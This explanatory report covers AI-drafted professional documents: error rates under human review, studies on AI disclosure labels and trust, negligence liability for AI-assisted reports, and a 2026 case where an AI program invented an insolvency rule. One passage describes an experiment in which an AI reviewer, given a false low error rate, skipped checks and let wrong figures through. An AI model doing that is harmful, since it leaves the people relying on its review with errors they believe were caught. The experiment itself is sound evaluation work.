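The complications can also combine. If half the errors are hard and the first reviewer also checks less carefully, about 173 errors remain. A firm that switched to AI drafts based on the calculation in the first row could end up with less accurate reports than before. Different inputs would change this result, but all three complications raise the residual error rate.

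The value of h should account for any checking that unaided work would normally receive. If a colleague would also have caught a third of the errors in the surveyor's own reports, h falls from 15% to 10%, and the checks on AI drafts must catch two-thirds of the errors in those drafts.

The required catch rate depends heavily on the gap between AI and human error rates. In the vendor's comparison of medical notes, hallucinations appeared in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own, so doctors would need to remove about 35% of the AI hallucinations to match the rate in their own notes. For the chest X-ray reports, the error rates were 12.3% for AI and 11.0% for humans, so reviewers would need to remove about 11% of the AI errors.

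*Counting the Bandages* includes a comparison from an experiment with management consultants. On a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, 15.5% of consultants working without AI got the answer wrong, compared with 40% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. The consultants with GPT-4 were also about 30% faster, saving roughly 47 minutes for every additional wrong answer. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were both faster and better. Newer models will also handle some tasks badly, and a firm that uses one average value of e for all its work won't see which ones.

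Better models make fewer errors, but they also make it reasonable to check less. *Counting the Bandages* works through an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. A reviewer who correctly balances checking time against the time lost to missed errors leaves errors in about 0.85% of documents, whether the drafts are wrong 30% of the time or 3% of the time. Better drafts save checking time but don't make the finished work more accurate until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. This result is theoretical and assumes that the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong.

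### More reports at the same error rate

AI can also increase the number of faulty reports by increasing the number of reports. Suppose the firm produced 1,000 reports without AI, of which 150 (15%) contained a material error. With AI drafts and two independent checks, it produces 2,000. The residual error rate falls to 13.3%, but 267 reports now contain a material error.

A buyer reading one report cares about the error rate, while an insurer that covers the whole firm will care about the total number of faulty reports. The extra output isn't necessarily bad, since 867 of the additional 1,000 reports are sound, and some of the clients who received them might otherwise have had no valuation.

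The calculation also assumes that the reviewers can handle twice the work. If they have half as much time for each report and both their catch rates fall to 20%, 384 of the 2,000 reports (19.2%) will contain an error, a higher rate than the surveyors had without AI.

### The error rate that a signature suggests

The lender knows none of these numbers and has to guess how reliable a report is from its two signatures. Suppose it assumes that each signatory catches 90% of errors and that their checks are independent. Even if it knows that 30% of AI drafts contain an error, it will expect only three faulty reports in 1,000. With the easy and hard errors described above, there are 155, about 50 times as many. The lender's estimate is too low because it overestimates how many errors each signatory catches and then multiplies the two miss rates as if the checks were independent.

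Experience can mislead the lender too. The lender may have learned over many years that about 15% of this surveyor's reports contain a material error. If the surveyor switches to AI drafts and catches a third of their errors, the rate rises to 20%, but the reports look the same and carry the same signature.

A reviewer who expects too few errors will check too little. *Counting the Bandages* tested this by telling an AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained a wrong figure when the true share was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the AI looked up nothing, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the researcher told it the true rate, it caught every error. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false 3% rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses.

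The researcher also told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A human lender may be more suspicious than one AI model following instructions about costs, but the lender faces the same decision with less information.

The lender could check some reports itself, but a short run of error-free ones proves little. If it examines 20 reports thoroughly and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 4.5%, it would need about 67 reports in a row without an error.

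## Do readers rely less on work when told that AI drafted it?

The lender could judge the valuation better if it knew how the surveyor had produced it. Suppose the surveyor adds a disclosure label telling the reader that AI produced or helped to produce the work. The lender might trust the surveyor less, rate the report as lower in quality, or be less persuaded by the valuation. It might also act differently, by lending less or by looking up the three comparable sales itself.

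Readers' opinions of the author, their belief in the work and their behaviour don't always change together. A lender that thinks less of the surveyor after learning that AI drafted the report, but lends the same amount, is relying on the report as much as before. Research on disclosure labels can look contradictory because some experiments measure opinions of the author and others measure belief or behaviour, and people often call all of these trust.

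### Trust in the person who used AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Even people who often used AI themselves had less trust in those who disclosed using it.

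*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises this research and attributes the drop to a feeling that using AI is less legitimate. The drop was smaller among people who had a positive view of AI. The paper also describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the text just as much when they believed its author had used AI, but thought the author was less qualified and had made less effort.

Doctors also lose some trust when people are told they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Trustworthiness averaged 3.88 points when AI wasn't mentioned, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the physician used it. A physician who used AI only for administration lost about as much trust as one who used it for diagnosis or treatment. These drops of 6% to 7% are much smaller than those Ober reports, so how much trust is lost through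 disclosure seems to depend heavily on the situation.

### How good the work seems

In late 2023, researchers at Duke University Health System tested how patients react to AI-drafted replies from their doctors. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) describe how 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel read invented exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers varied the label independently of who wrote the reply, so some patients saw an AI reply labelled as a doctor's, or a doctor's reply labelled as AI.

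On a five-point scale, patients' satisfaction was 0.13 points lower for replies labelled as AI-written than for those labelled as human-written, and 0.09 points lower than for unlabelled replies. But they rated replies that AI had actually written 0.30 points higher than doctors' replies. The two effects did not significantly interact, so a correctly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled doctor's reply. Overall, patients were satisfied in 78% of responses to replies labelled as AI-written, compared with 82% for those labelled as human-written.

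Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may have the opposite of automation bias. Their experiment can't establish this, because physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so patients had no wrong advice to follow or reject.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also varied the true source and the label separately, with similar results. An AI label lowered the average trust score from 3.80 to 3.67, while text from a language model scored 3.85 and text from people 3.62. Readers gave the highest scores to AI text labeled as human-written. Clients see a similar combination when a professional signs an AI draft without mentioning the model, although the professional may also have improved the text.

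An AI label can lower ratings even when AI wasn't used. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all of the posts. Labelling them as AI-generated or AI-edited lowered their credibility ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Both here and in the Duke study, the label changed ratings by about 3% of the scale's range.

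These drops are small, but they don't seem to be limited to online volunteers. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited effects on anything else. Not everyone reacts the same way. Landrum et al. (2026) found that clinicians were still more credible than AI as a source of health advice, but that people sceptical of medical authority may rate AI advice more favourably.

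### Whether the work still persuades

People can rate a text slightly lower and still believe it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read a message from GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

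The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The rise with the AI label was about one point smaller than with the human label and almost the same as with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. About nine in ten people believed the label about who wrote the message, so these results weren't due to people ignoring the labels.

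The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect from the AI label. The results are consistent with the label reducing support by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, or 18% of the message's effect, but not with it cancelling most of that effect. Older people may be more sensitive to the AI label, because their support rose about three points less with it than with the human label.

The experiment's design may have kept the label from making the messages less persuasive. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering description than "AI-generated", which might explain why people thought the messages just as accurate with the label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. Nobody stood to lose money by being persuaded, so participants had less reason to be careful than a lender deciding on a mortgage.

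### What readers do next

Each post in Long and colleagues' experiment had a link to more information. People clicked the links about as often with an AI label as without one, but they rarely clicked, averaging 0.31 clicks out of four opportunities.

Participants did learn less from the labelled posts. They answered two questions about each post after reading it, and Long and colleagues write that those who saw an AI label knew 17% less. This overstates the result, because the 17% appears to be a reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79% of the questions right, so a 17% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 76%, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer out of eight. A similar badge stating that AI had not been involved had no such effect, so the badge itself probably didn't distract people. More likely, they paid less attention to the text once they thought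 AI had made it, instead of checking it more carefully.

Readers may also look at sources more often when told that AI helped to write a text. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, asked 40 people to read short news articles that AI had helped to write. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the original source. They did so for 31% of articles without an AI label, 42% with a one-line label and 46% with a detailed label. They said they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet after 50% of sessions without labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed labels.

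All participants read the unlabelled articles first, so some of these changes may be due to practice or tiredness. In interviews, they more often said they had looked at a source out of interest in the topic than out of distrust of the article. The token revealed only the source's headline and the publisher's logo, which would rarely expose an error. The analysis also excluded six people who had failed to notice or read a label in at least one session. The researchers had told everyone to read the labels, so ordinary readers probably miss them more often.

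An intermediary may need an AI label even more than the final reader, because the intermediary can still correct the draft. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a computer science background, most of them students, to edit research paper abstracts. Some abstracts came from published papers and others from GPT-4o. Each participant edited three and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of the three.

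| Abstract | Average edit when the author was not named | Average edit when the author was named |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310 characters | 248 characters |
| Written by GPT-4o | 245 characters | 211 characters |

Telling participants that AI had written the abstract did not make them edit more. They edited slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. Telling them that a person had written it reduced their editing by a fifth, which was statistically significant. The K&L Gates partner in *Lacey* showed similar deference to a trusted colleague.

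The number of characters changed is a poor measure of checking, since correcting one wrong digit could matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Hazra and colleagues also did not plant any errors in the abstracts. Reviewers accepted 77% of the edited AI abstracts when the editors knew AI had written them and 71% when they didn't. Knowing may have led to better edits, but the difference could also be due to chance.

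### Labels that mention a human reviewer

Calling the valuation "AI-generated" would be misleading, because the surveyor inspected the house and edited the report. A more accurate label would state that AI drafted the report and a qualified surveyor reviewed it. In most experiments, such labels do little to restore readers' trust.

Schilke and Reimann told people that a human had reviewed the AI's output, or that AI had done only the proofreading, but trust still fell in every case. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI".

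*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* attributed the same advice to a human, to AI, or to a human and AI together. In the first of its two studies, which had about 1,050 participants, people rated the advice as less reliable when the label mentioned AI. The drop was about the same for AI alone (0.28 standard deviations) as for a human with AI (0.29). The second study found the same pattern. Neither AI label affected how easy people thought the advice was to understand.

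The order in which a label lists the human and the AI may matter. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge flawed arguments, compared five ways of describing who had written a comment.

| Label | Average trust in the commenter | Average overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| AI + human | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| No source given | 2.83 | 3.11 |

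Descriptions that put the human first lowered trust about 40% as much as the AI label did, while those that put AI first lowered it about 80% as much. An AI draft that a professional reviews fits the AI-first description better.

Comments with no stated source had the lowest scores in this experiment, but Duke's patients rated unlabelled replies about as highly as replies with a human label. This may be because the replies looked like messages from their doctor's office, so the patients assumed that the doctor had written them. The lender has even more reason to assume that the surveyor wrote a valuation the surveyor signed.

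Explaining what AI did may help more than a short label. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi showing that people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. When Altay and Gilardi defined the term to mean that AI had a more limited role, such as improving clarity, the label's negative effect disappeared.

In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, one detailed label explained that AI had written most of the article and that human editors had reviewed it. Four of the 18 people who read articles with this label chose to subscribe, compared with six of the 16 who saw a single line stating that AI had largely generated the article. These numbers are too small to show that mentioning the review did any harm, and the longer label also described AI's role in more detail and gave an address for reporting errors. Of the 34 participants whose answers were analysed, 22 said they preferred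 the detailed labels, mostly because these labels were more open.

The most popular disclosure can also be misleading. Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosures, and a third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The sentence doesn't mention AI, and it names the doctor as the writer even if the doctor only approved a draft.

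### When only some documents have a label

Labels can also affect how people see documents that don't have one. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that fact-check warnings on some false news stories made people less likely to believe those stories, but more likely to believe false stories without a warning. They called this the implied truth effect. A reader who knows that somebody is checking stories may assume that a story with no warning has passed.

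When some documents carry AI labels, readers may similarly assume that a document without one is a person's work. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. One group saw no labels, while the other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

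The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), false claims shown with human-made images seemed more credible when AI labels were in use.

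Some of this effect may be reasonable. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, half of all the images involved AI, but in the groups that saw labels, only three of the nine unlabelled images did. A participant who knew this would have been right to trust the unlabelled images a little more, though not to assume that none of them involved AI.

These studies used images, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for professional documents. But a lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that 60 of 100 valuations began as AI drafts and surveyors label 30 of them. A lender who concludes that AI wasn't involved in the 70 unlabelled reports will be wrong about the other 30, or 43% of the 70.

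### Do labels help readers find errors?

The most useful label would make readers more suspicious of faulty documents than of sound ones. Most of the experiments above can't show whether labels do this, because they didn't compare correct and incorrect text. But in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on the images reduced belief in the posts even when the claims were true.

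General suspicion can still help if it leads to checking. Suppose 20 of 100 labelled valuations contain an error, and the lender picks ten at random to check thoroughly. On average it will find two errors. If the label makes the lender check 30, it will find six on average, but it will also spend time on 24 sound reports because the label doesn't help it tell which reports are faulty. If the lender responds only by lending slightly less on every house, it won't find any errors.

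The lender can also use labels to judge AI-drafted reports as a group. If 20% of AI-drafted reports and 15% of other reports still contained an error after review, the lender would be right to trust the labelled ones slightly less, but the label wouldn't help it identify the invented sale.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) covers a related problem, how people use advice from AI systems that an organisation provides, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. Users may reasonably think that such a system speaks for the organisation. The paper distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can do one without the others. Of the 18 studies it tabulates, almost all examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. Few of the studies involve such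 systems in real use.

General warnings did little in these studies. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. A third study, with 400 participants, tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging reliance. All three methods reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI.

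More specific information was more promising. People found more errors when they were told where the AI system tended to fail. They also relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

This suggests that the surveyor should disclose what the model did and what the surveyor checked. "AI was used in preparing this report" doesn't tell the lender which parts to check. If the surveyor disclosed that a model proposed the three comparables and that the surveyor looked up only two, the lender would know to check the third, which was invented. Few surveyors would send such a note without first looking up the third sale themselves, which would be even better.

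An organisation can also undermine its own warning by advertising the system as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that post disclaimers often do this, which encourages people to treat the system's answers as already checked.

### When readers have to be told

China began requiring labels on all AI-generated content, including text, in September 2025, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. The European Union's rule on AI-written text, Article 50(4) of its AI Act, is much narrower. It requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Most professional work isn't covered, including valuations sent to lenders, letters of advice and patients' discharge notes, because it isn't published. A consultant's review of a welfare system could be covered if a European government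 published it.

Even then, the organisation doesn't need to disclose AI use if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty therefore mainly affects text that nobody has reviewed or taken responsibility for. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so it is unclear whether a review that skipped the citations, as in *Lacey*, would be enough.

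Under the Act's timetable, Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the maximum fine for breaking the Act's labelling rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and say the EU isn't due to re-examine these rules until August 2028.

A professional may have a separate duty to tell the client about AI use. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers that hiding AI use from a client may breach the professional's duty. Like the RICS standard, this duty protects the lender as the client, but the buyer might still not be told.

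Courts differ on whether lawyers must disclose AI drafting. Since 2024, the Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration in documents prepared for a case if they contain AI-generated content. The Supreme Court of New South Wales went further for evidence in 2025, requiring affidavits to state that generative AI did not produce their contents. In the United States, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but dropped the proposal in 2024. New York's model rule relies instead on a certificate of careful review, which doesn't tell the judge whether AI was used.

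### Why people keep quiet

Disclosure has an immediate cost, while concealment has a cost only if someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when a third party exposed a person's AI use than when the person disclosed it. But exposure may be unlikely. If disclosure would cost the surveyor D in lost trust, exposure would cost E, and the chance of exposure is p, concealment costs less on average when:

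p < D / E

Suppose disclosing AI use reduces a client's trust by 18%, and being found out reduces it by 36% (the second figure is invented). A surveyor who cares only about trust would then do better to disclose only if the chance of being found out was above 50%. The real chance may be far lower, because a lender who receives a well-written report usually has no way of discovering that a model drafted it.

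To test the effect of being found out, Long and colleagues told some participants, after they had seen all the posts, that the CDC had used AI and chosen not to disclose it. These participants rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those who had seen a label from the start. Long and colleagues conclude that early disclosure made the posts less credible but did not damage the agency's own credibility. A well-known institution that expects journalists to look into its work therefore has good reason to disclose, but a small surveying firm that nobody is investigating has much less.

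Professionals often seem to use AI without disclosing it. In the Thomson Reuters surveys, about a third of professionals used AI tools without their organisation's knowledge, and most corporate clients didn't know whether their outside firms used AI. The surveys don't establish why people didn't disclose it. Some may have feared losing trust, some may have been avoiding their employer's rules, and others may never have been asked.

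Voluntary disclosure also puts honest professionals at a disadvantage. If one surveyor labels AI-drafted reports and a competitor doesn't, clients may trust the first surveyor less and, if the implied truth effect applies to these reports, may trust the competitor more. Requiring both to disclose would remove the competitor's advantage, but only if someone can tell when the competitor breaks the rule.

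Another approach is to penalize people less for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann recommend that employers treat AI use as normal and legitimate. The Federal Court of Canada says it won't hold a declaration of AI use, by itself, against the party that makes it. The penalty may also shrink on its own as people become more familiar with AI, as both Schilke and Reimann and Cavalier and colleagues suggest. Duke surveyed its patients in 2023 and Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, so readers may already react differently.

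## Whom can a professional be liable to for an AI-drafted error?

Suppose the report with the invented sale valued the house at £400,000, and the buyer paid that price when the house was worth only £340,000. The lender hired the surveyor and can sue for breach of contract. The buyer has no contract with the surveyor, so any claim depends on negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for losses they cause by carelessness. Courts worked out most of the rules on claims like the buyer's long before anyone drafted with AI.

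### Why financial loss is harder to claim

*AI liability*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists what a claimant in England must prove. The professional must have owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing loss to a particular person or class. The professional must have breached that duty by working below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession. The breach must have caused the loss, which usually means the loss would not have happened without it. The loss must also have been foreseeable.

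A claim fails if any of these is missing. For example, even an extremely careless surveyor can owe nothing to a buyer who would have paid the same price whatever the report said.

Duty is rarely in dispute when carelessness physically injures someone. A surveyor who carelessly runs over a pedestrian is liable to that pedestrian, and a car accident can injure only a limited number of people. But any number of people can lose money by relying on a careless report, while the surveyor earns one fee and may never learn who they are. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, warned against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

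Another objection is that readers who want a statement guaranteed can pay for a guarantee, and some legal scholars think the courts should have left the matter to contract. English and American judges have mostly compromised. They allow claims for negligent misstatement, meaning a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied, but only if the person who made the statement had a special link to the person who lost money.

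### From a bank reference to a house valuation

The modern English rule comes from *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, a case about a bank reference. According to isurv's summary, an advertising agency was about to place orders for a company and would have to pay for them if the company didn't. It asked about the company's finances, and the company's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on it and lost money.

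The agency lost because of those two words. But the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1963 that without them the bank could have owed the agency a duty of care. Lord Reid reasoned that people who know someone is trusting their skill can stay silent, answer with a warning, or answer without one. Those who answer without a warning accept some responsibility for being careful. The reader must also have relied on the answer, and that reliance must have been reasonable.

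The case closest to the surveyor example is *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, from 1989. According to Estates Gazette's report, Mrs Smith applied to a building society for a mortgage on a house in Norwich and paid £36.89 for a valuation. The society hired the surveyors, whose inspector noticed that the first-floor chimney breasts had been removed but did not check what was supporting the chimneys above. The surveyors' report said the house needed no essential repairs. Mrs Smith received a copy and bought the house for £18,000. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof.

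The Lords held the surveyors liable to her even though the building society was their client. Lord Griffiths required that the loss be foreseeable, that the relationship be close enough, and that it be just and reasonable to impose a duty. The relationship was close enough because surveyors knew that about 90% of such buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and the buyer's fee paid for the work.

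The Lords decided a second case at the same time, in which the buyers never saw the valuation. Mr and Mrs Harris assumed from their council's offer of an £8,505 loan that its valuer had found nothing seriously wrong with the house. He had missed serious settlement, and the Lords held the council liable for his mistake. A buyer can therefore rely on a valuation without reading it if the valuer knows that buyers treat the loan offer as a sign that the house is worth the money.

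Lord Griffiths limited the duty to the person buying the house and would not have extended it to later owners. He left open whether it should apply to industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses, whose buyers might be expected to pay for their own survey. The Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Scullion v Bank of Scotland* (2011), holding that a lender's valuer owed no duty to a man who was buying a flat to rent out. *Negligent Valuation Casebook* (de Silva, 2021) lists *Scullion* among the authorities on when a valuer owes a duty without a contract.

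### Readers the professional did not have in mind

A year after Mrs Smith's case, the House of Lords rejected a claim against a company's auditors in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had relied on Fidelity's audited accounts when it bought shares in the company and took it over. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost over £400,000, according to E-Law Resources' summary of the case. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares.

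Auditors can easily foresee that investors will read published accounts, so the Lords required more than foresight. The auditors had prepared their report so that Fidelity's shareholders could oversee the company together, but Caparo used it to decide on a takeover. According to SuperLawGH's *Case Brief* (2025), the person making the statement must know who will receive it and for what purpose, and the recipient must then rely on it and lose money.

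A professional can occasionally be liable to someone who did not rely on their work. In *White v Jones* (1995), a father told his solicitors to draw up a new will leaving £9,000 to each of his two daughters, but they delayed and he died before it was done. The daughters had not acted on anything the solicitors wrote. But the father's estate had lost nothing, so nobody except the daughters could sue for the loss. The House of Lords allowed their claim by three votes to two. If a solicitor used AI to draft a will and didn't notice that it left out a gift, the intended recipient could probably sue on the same basis, even without having seen the draft.

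Someone who relies on a statement without checking it can lose a claim if checking would have been easy. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender by email that the borrower was repaying its whole loan. The lender gave up its security without looking at its own file, which would have exposed the mistake. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a reasonable lender would have checked and the solicitor had no reason to expect otherwise. This makes it difficult to sue the other side's lawyer over an invented case that anyone could have looked up.

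### The American versions

Cardozo's warning comes from *Ultramares v. Touche*. Accountants had certified a company's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing the company would show them to lenders and others. One lender relied on a copy and lost money. The court refused to let the lender sue for negligence because the lender had no contract with the accountants or anything close to one, though the lender could still try to prove fraud.

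New York has since relaxed the rule slightly. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), a third party can sue accountants who knew the particular purpose of their report and knew that this party intended to rely on it. The accountants must also have done something that linked them to the third party and showed that they understood it would rely on the report.

Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. The section covers people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business. They are liable only to the person or limited group they meant to guide, or knew their client meant to guide, and only for losses in the transaction the information was meant to influence or one much like it. They can be liable to a reader whose name they don't know. The reader's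 reliance must be justifiable, so a reader who ignores an obvious error may have no claim.

In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court applied this approach to investors who had lost money in Osborne, a computer company. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to the client, but that other people can sue for negligent misrepresentation if they belong to the group the auditor meant to influence. The court thought investors could protect themselves by doing their own research or paying for their own audit. That argument is less convincing for someone buying a first home.

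### What AI drafting changes

None of these rules depends on what the professional used to write the document. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a full legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It examines who is liable when AI causes harm that nobody intended.

AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI either. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, as an employer does for an employee, and an AI model is not a person. But an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

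Using AI does not change the professional's duty. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not AI helps to read the scan.

AI matters more when a court decides whether the professional breached that duty. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failures that the taskforce thinks could amount to negligence, including not investigating a tool before using it, not understanding its limits, not testing whether it suits the task and not supervising its output. A surveyor who signs a valuation without checking a sale that a model supplied would find that hard to defend.

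Avoiding AI may also be negligent. The taskforce gives the examples of a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is very good at finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions. A&O Shearman object that professionals should normally be left to use their own judgement when choosing between suitable tools. They expect liability mainly where the tool would have made a big difference, as it would for the radiologist's patient.

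In every case, the court judges the professional's care and not the result, so missing an error is not in itself a breach. Even good reviewers miss some errors. A competent surveyor might search for comparables properly and still overlook one. The buyer would then have no claim in negligence for the resulting loss, because the surveyor did what a reasonable surveyor would do.

An omission can still breach a professional's duty of care. In 1951 the judge Lord Denning wrote that professionals must take care in the "work which results in their reports" as well as in the reports, and the House of Lords quoted this with approval in *Smith v Bush*. A surveyor who never searches for other sales can therefore be liable for missing a cheaper one, even if every sentence in the report is true.

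### Adopting a statement that a model wrote

According to the taskforce, people can be liable for statements they make, statements someone makes on their behalf, and statements they adopt, so someone sued for a false sentence may be liable even if a model wrote it. Enyo Law note that no English court has decided whether AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, and that whether a person has adopted a statement depends on the facts.

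That uncertainty matters most for chatbots that answer customers directly. It matters much less for a signed valuation, because the surveyor presents the contents as a professional opinion. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person who passes on text as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. An intermediary who signs an AI draft, by contrast, is in effect vouching for its contents.

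The statement isn't binding, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases in this area have reached the courts. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement's views on professionals are also the safest part of it to rely on, since they mostly apply settled rules to a new tool.

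### An invented rule in a letter to the court

Claimants usually struggle to find out how a professional produced a document. But in the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen had 59 pages of a solicitor's conversations with an AI program, so the error can be traced almost minute by minute.

An insolvency practitioner, who winds up failed companies, was changing firms and needed a court order to transfer his cases to someone else. The law firm Pinsent Masons prepared the application, including a draft order that would also have released him from liability as liquidator. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to grant that release.

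A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program answered that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules expressly allowed it. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program quoted a paragraph that does not exist and advised checking the official text before relying on it.

Lawyer A emailed the paragraph to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power and found none, so she thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed. On 30 March the AI program drafted a letter to the court. Neither Poulton nor Steven Cottee, the partner in charge, knew that AI had written it. Cottee took the quotation at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". Poulton gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it.

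After both had approved the letter, Lawyer A asked the program for the rule again. The program repeated the paragraph but could not verify it, and its output included several warnings to look it up. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but still presented the passage as the text of the rule, and sent the letter nine minutes after the last warning.

Mullen was surprised never to have noticed such a clear rule and looked it up. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may make an application. When the court asked for an explanation, Lawyer A went back to the AI program and pasted in the real rule. The program replied that the quoted wording "simply does not exist in this rule" and drafted an admission. Lawyer A asked for changes. Poulton, who had been told that the passage was a summary, wanted the letter to explain that. The letter described the passage to the court as a "summary conclusion" drawn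 from several provisions. The judge found this explanation impossible to accept.

AI therefore invented the rule, but the judge thought the second misleading letter came mainly from people using the program to try to justify the first, rather than from hallucination. The judge made no final findings of fact, partly because Lawyer A had not given evidence, but accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead the court.

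### Punishing a lawyer and paying for a loss

The outcome was a public reprimand for the firm, Poulton and Cottee, and an investigation by the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. Mullen decided that contempt proceedings against Lawyer A would be disproportionate. The judge awarded no damages. The firm agreed to pay the extra costs the letters had caused its clients, including the cost of hiring new solicitors.

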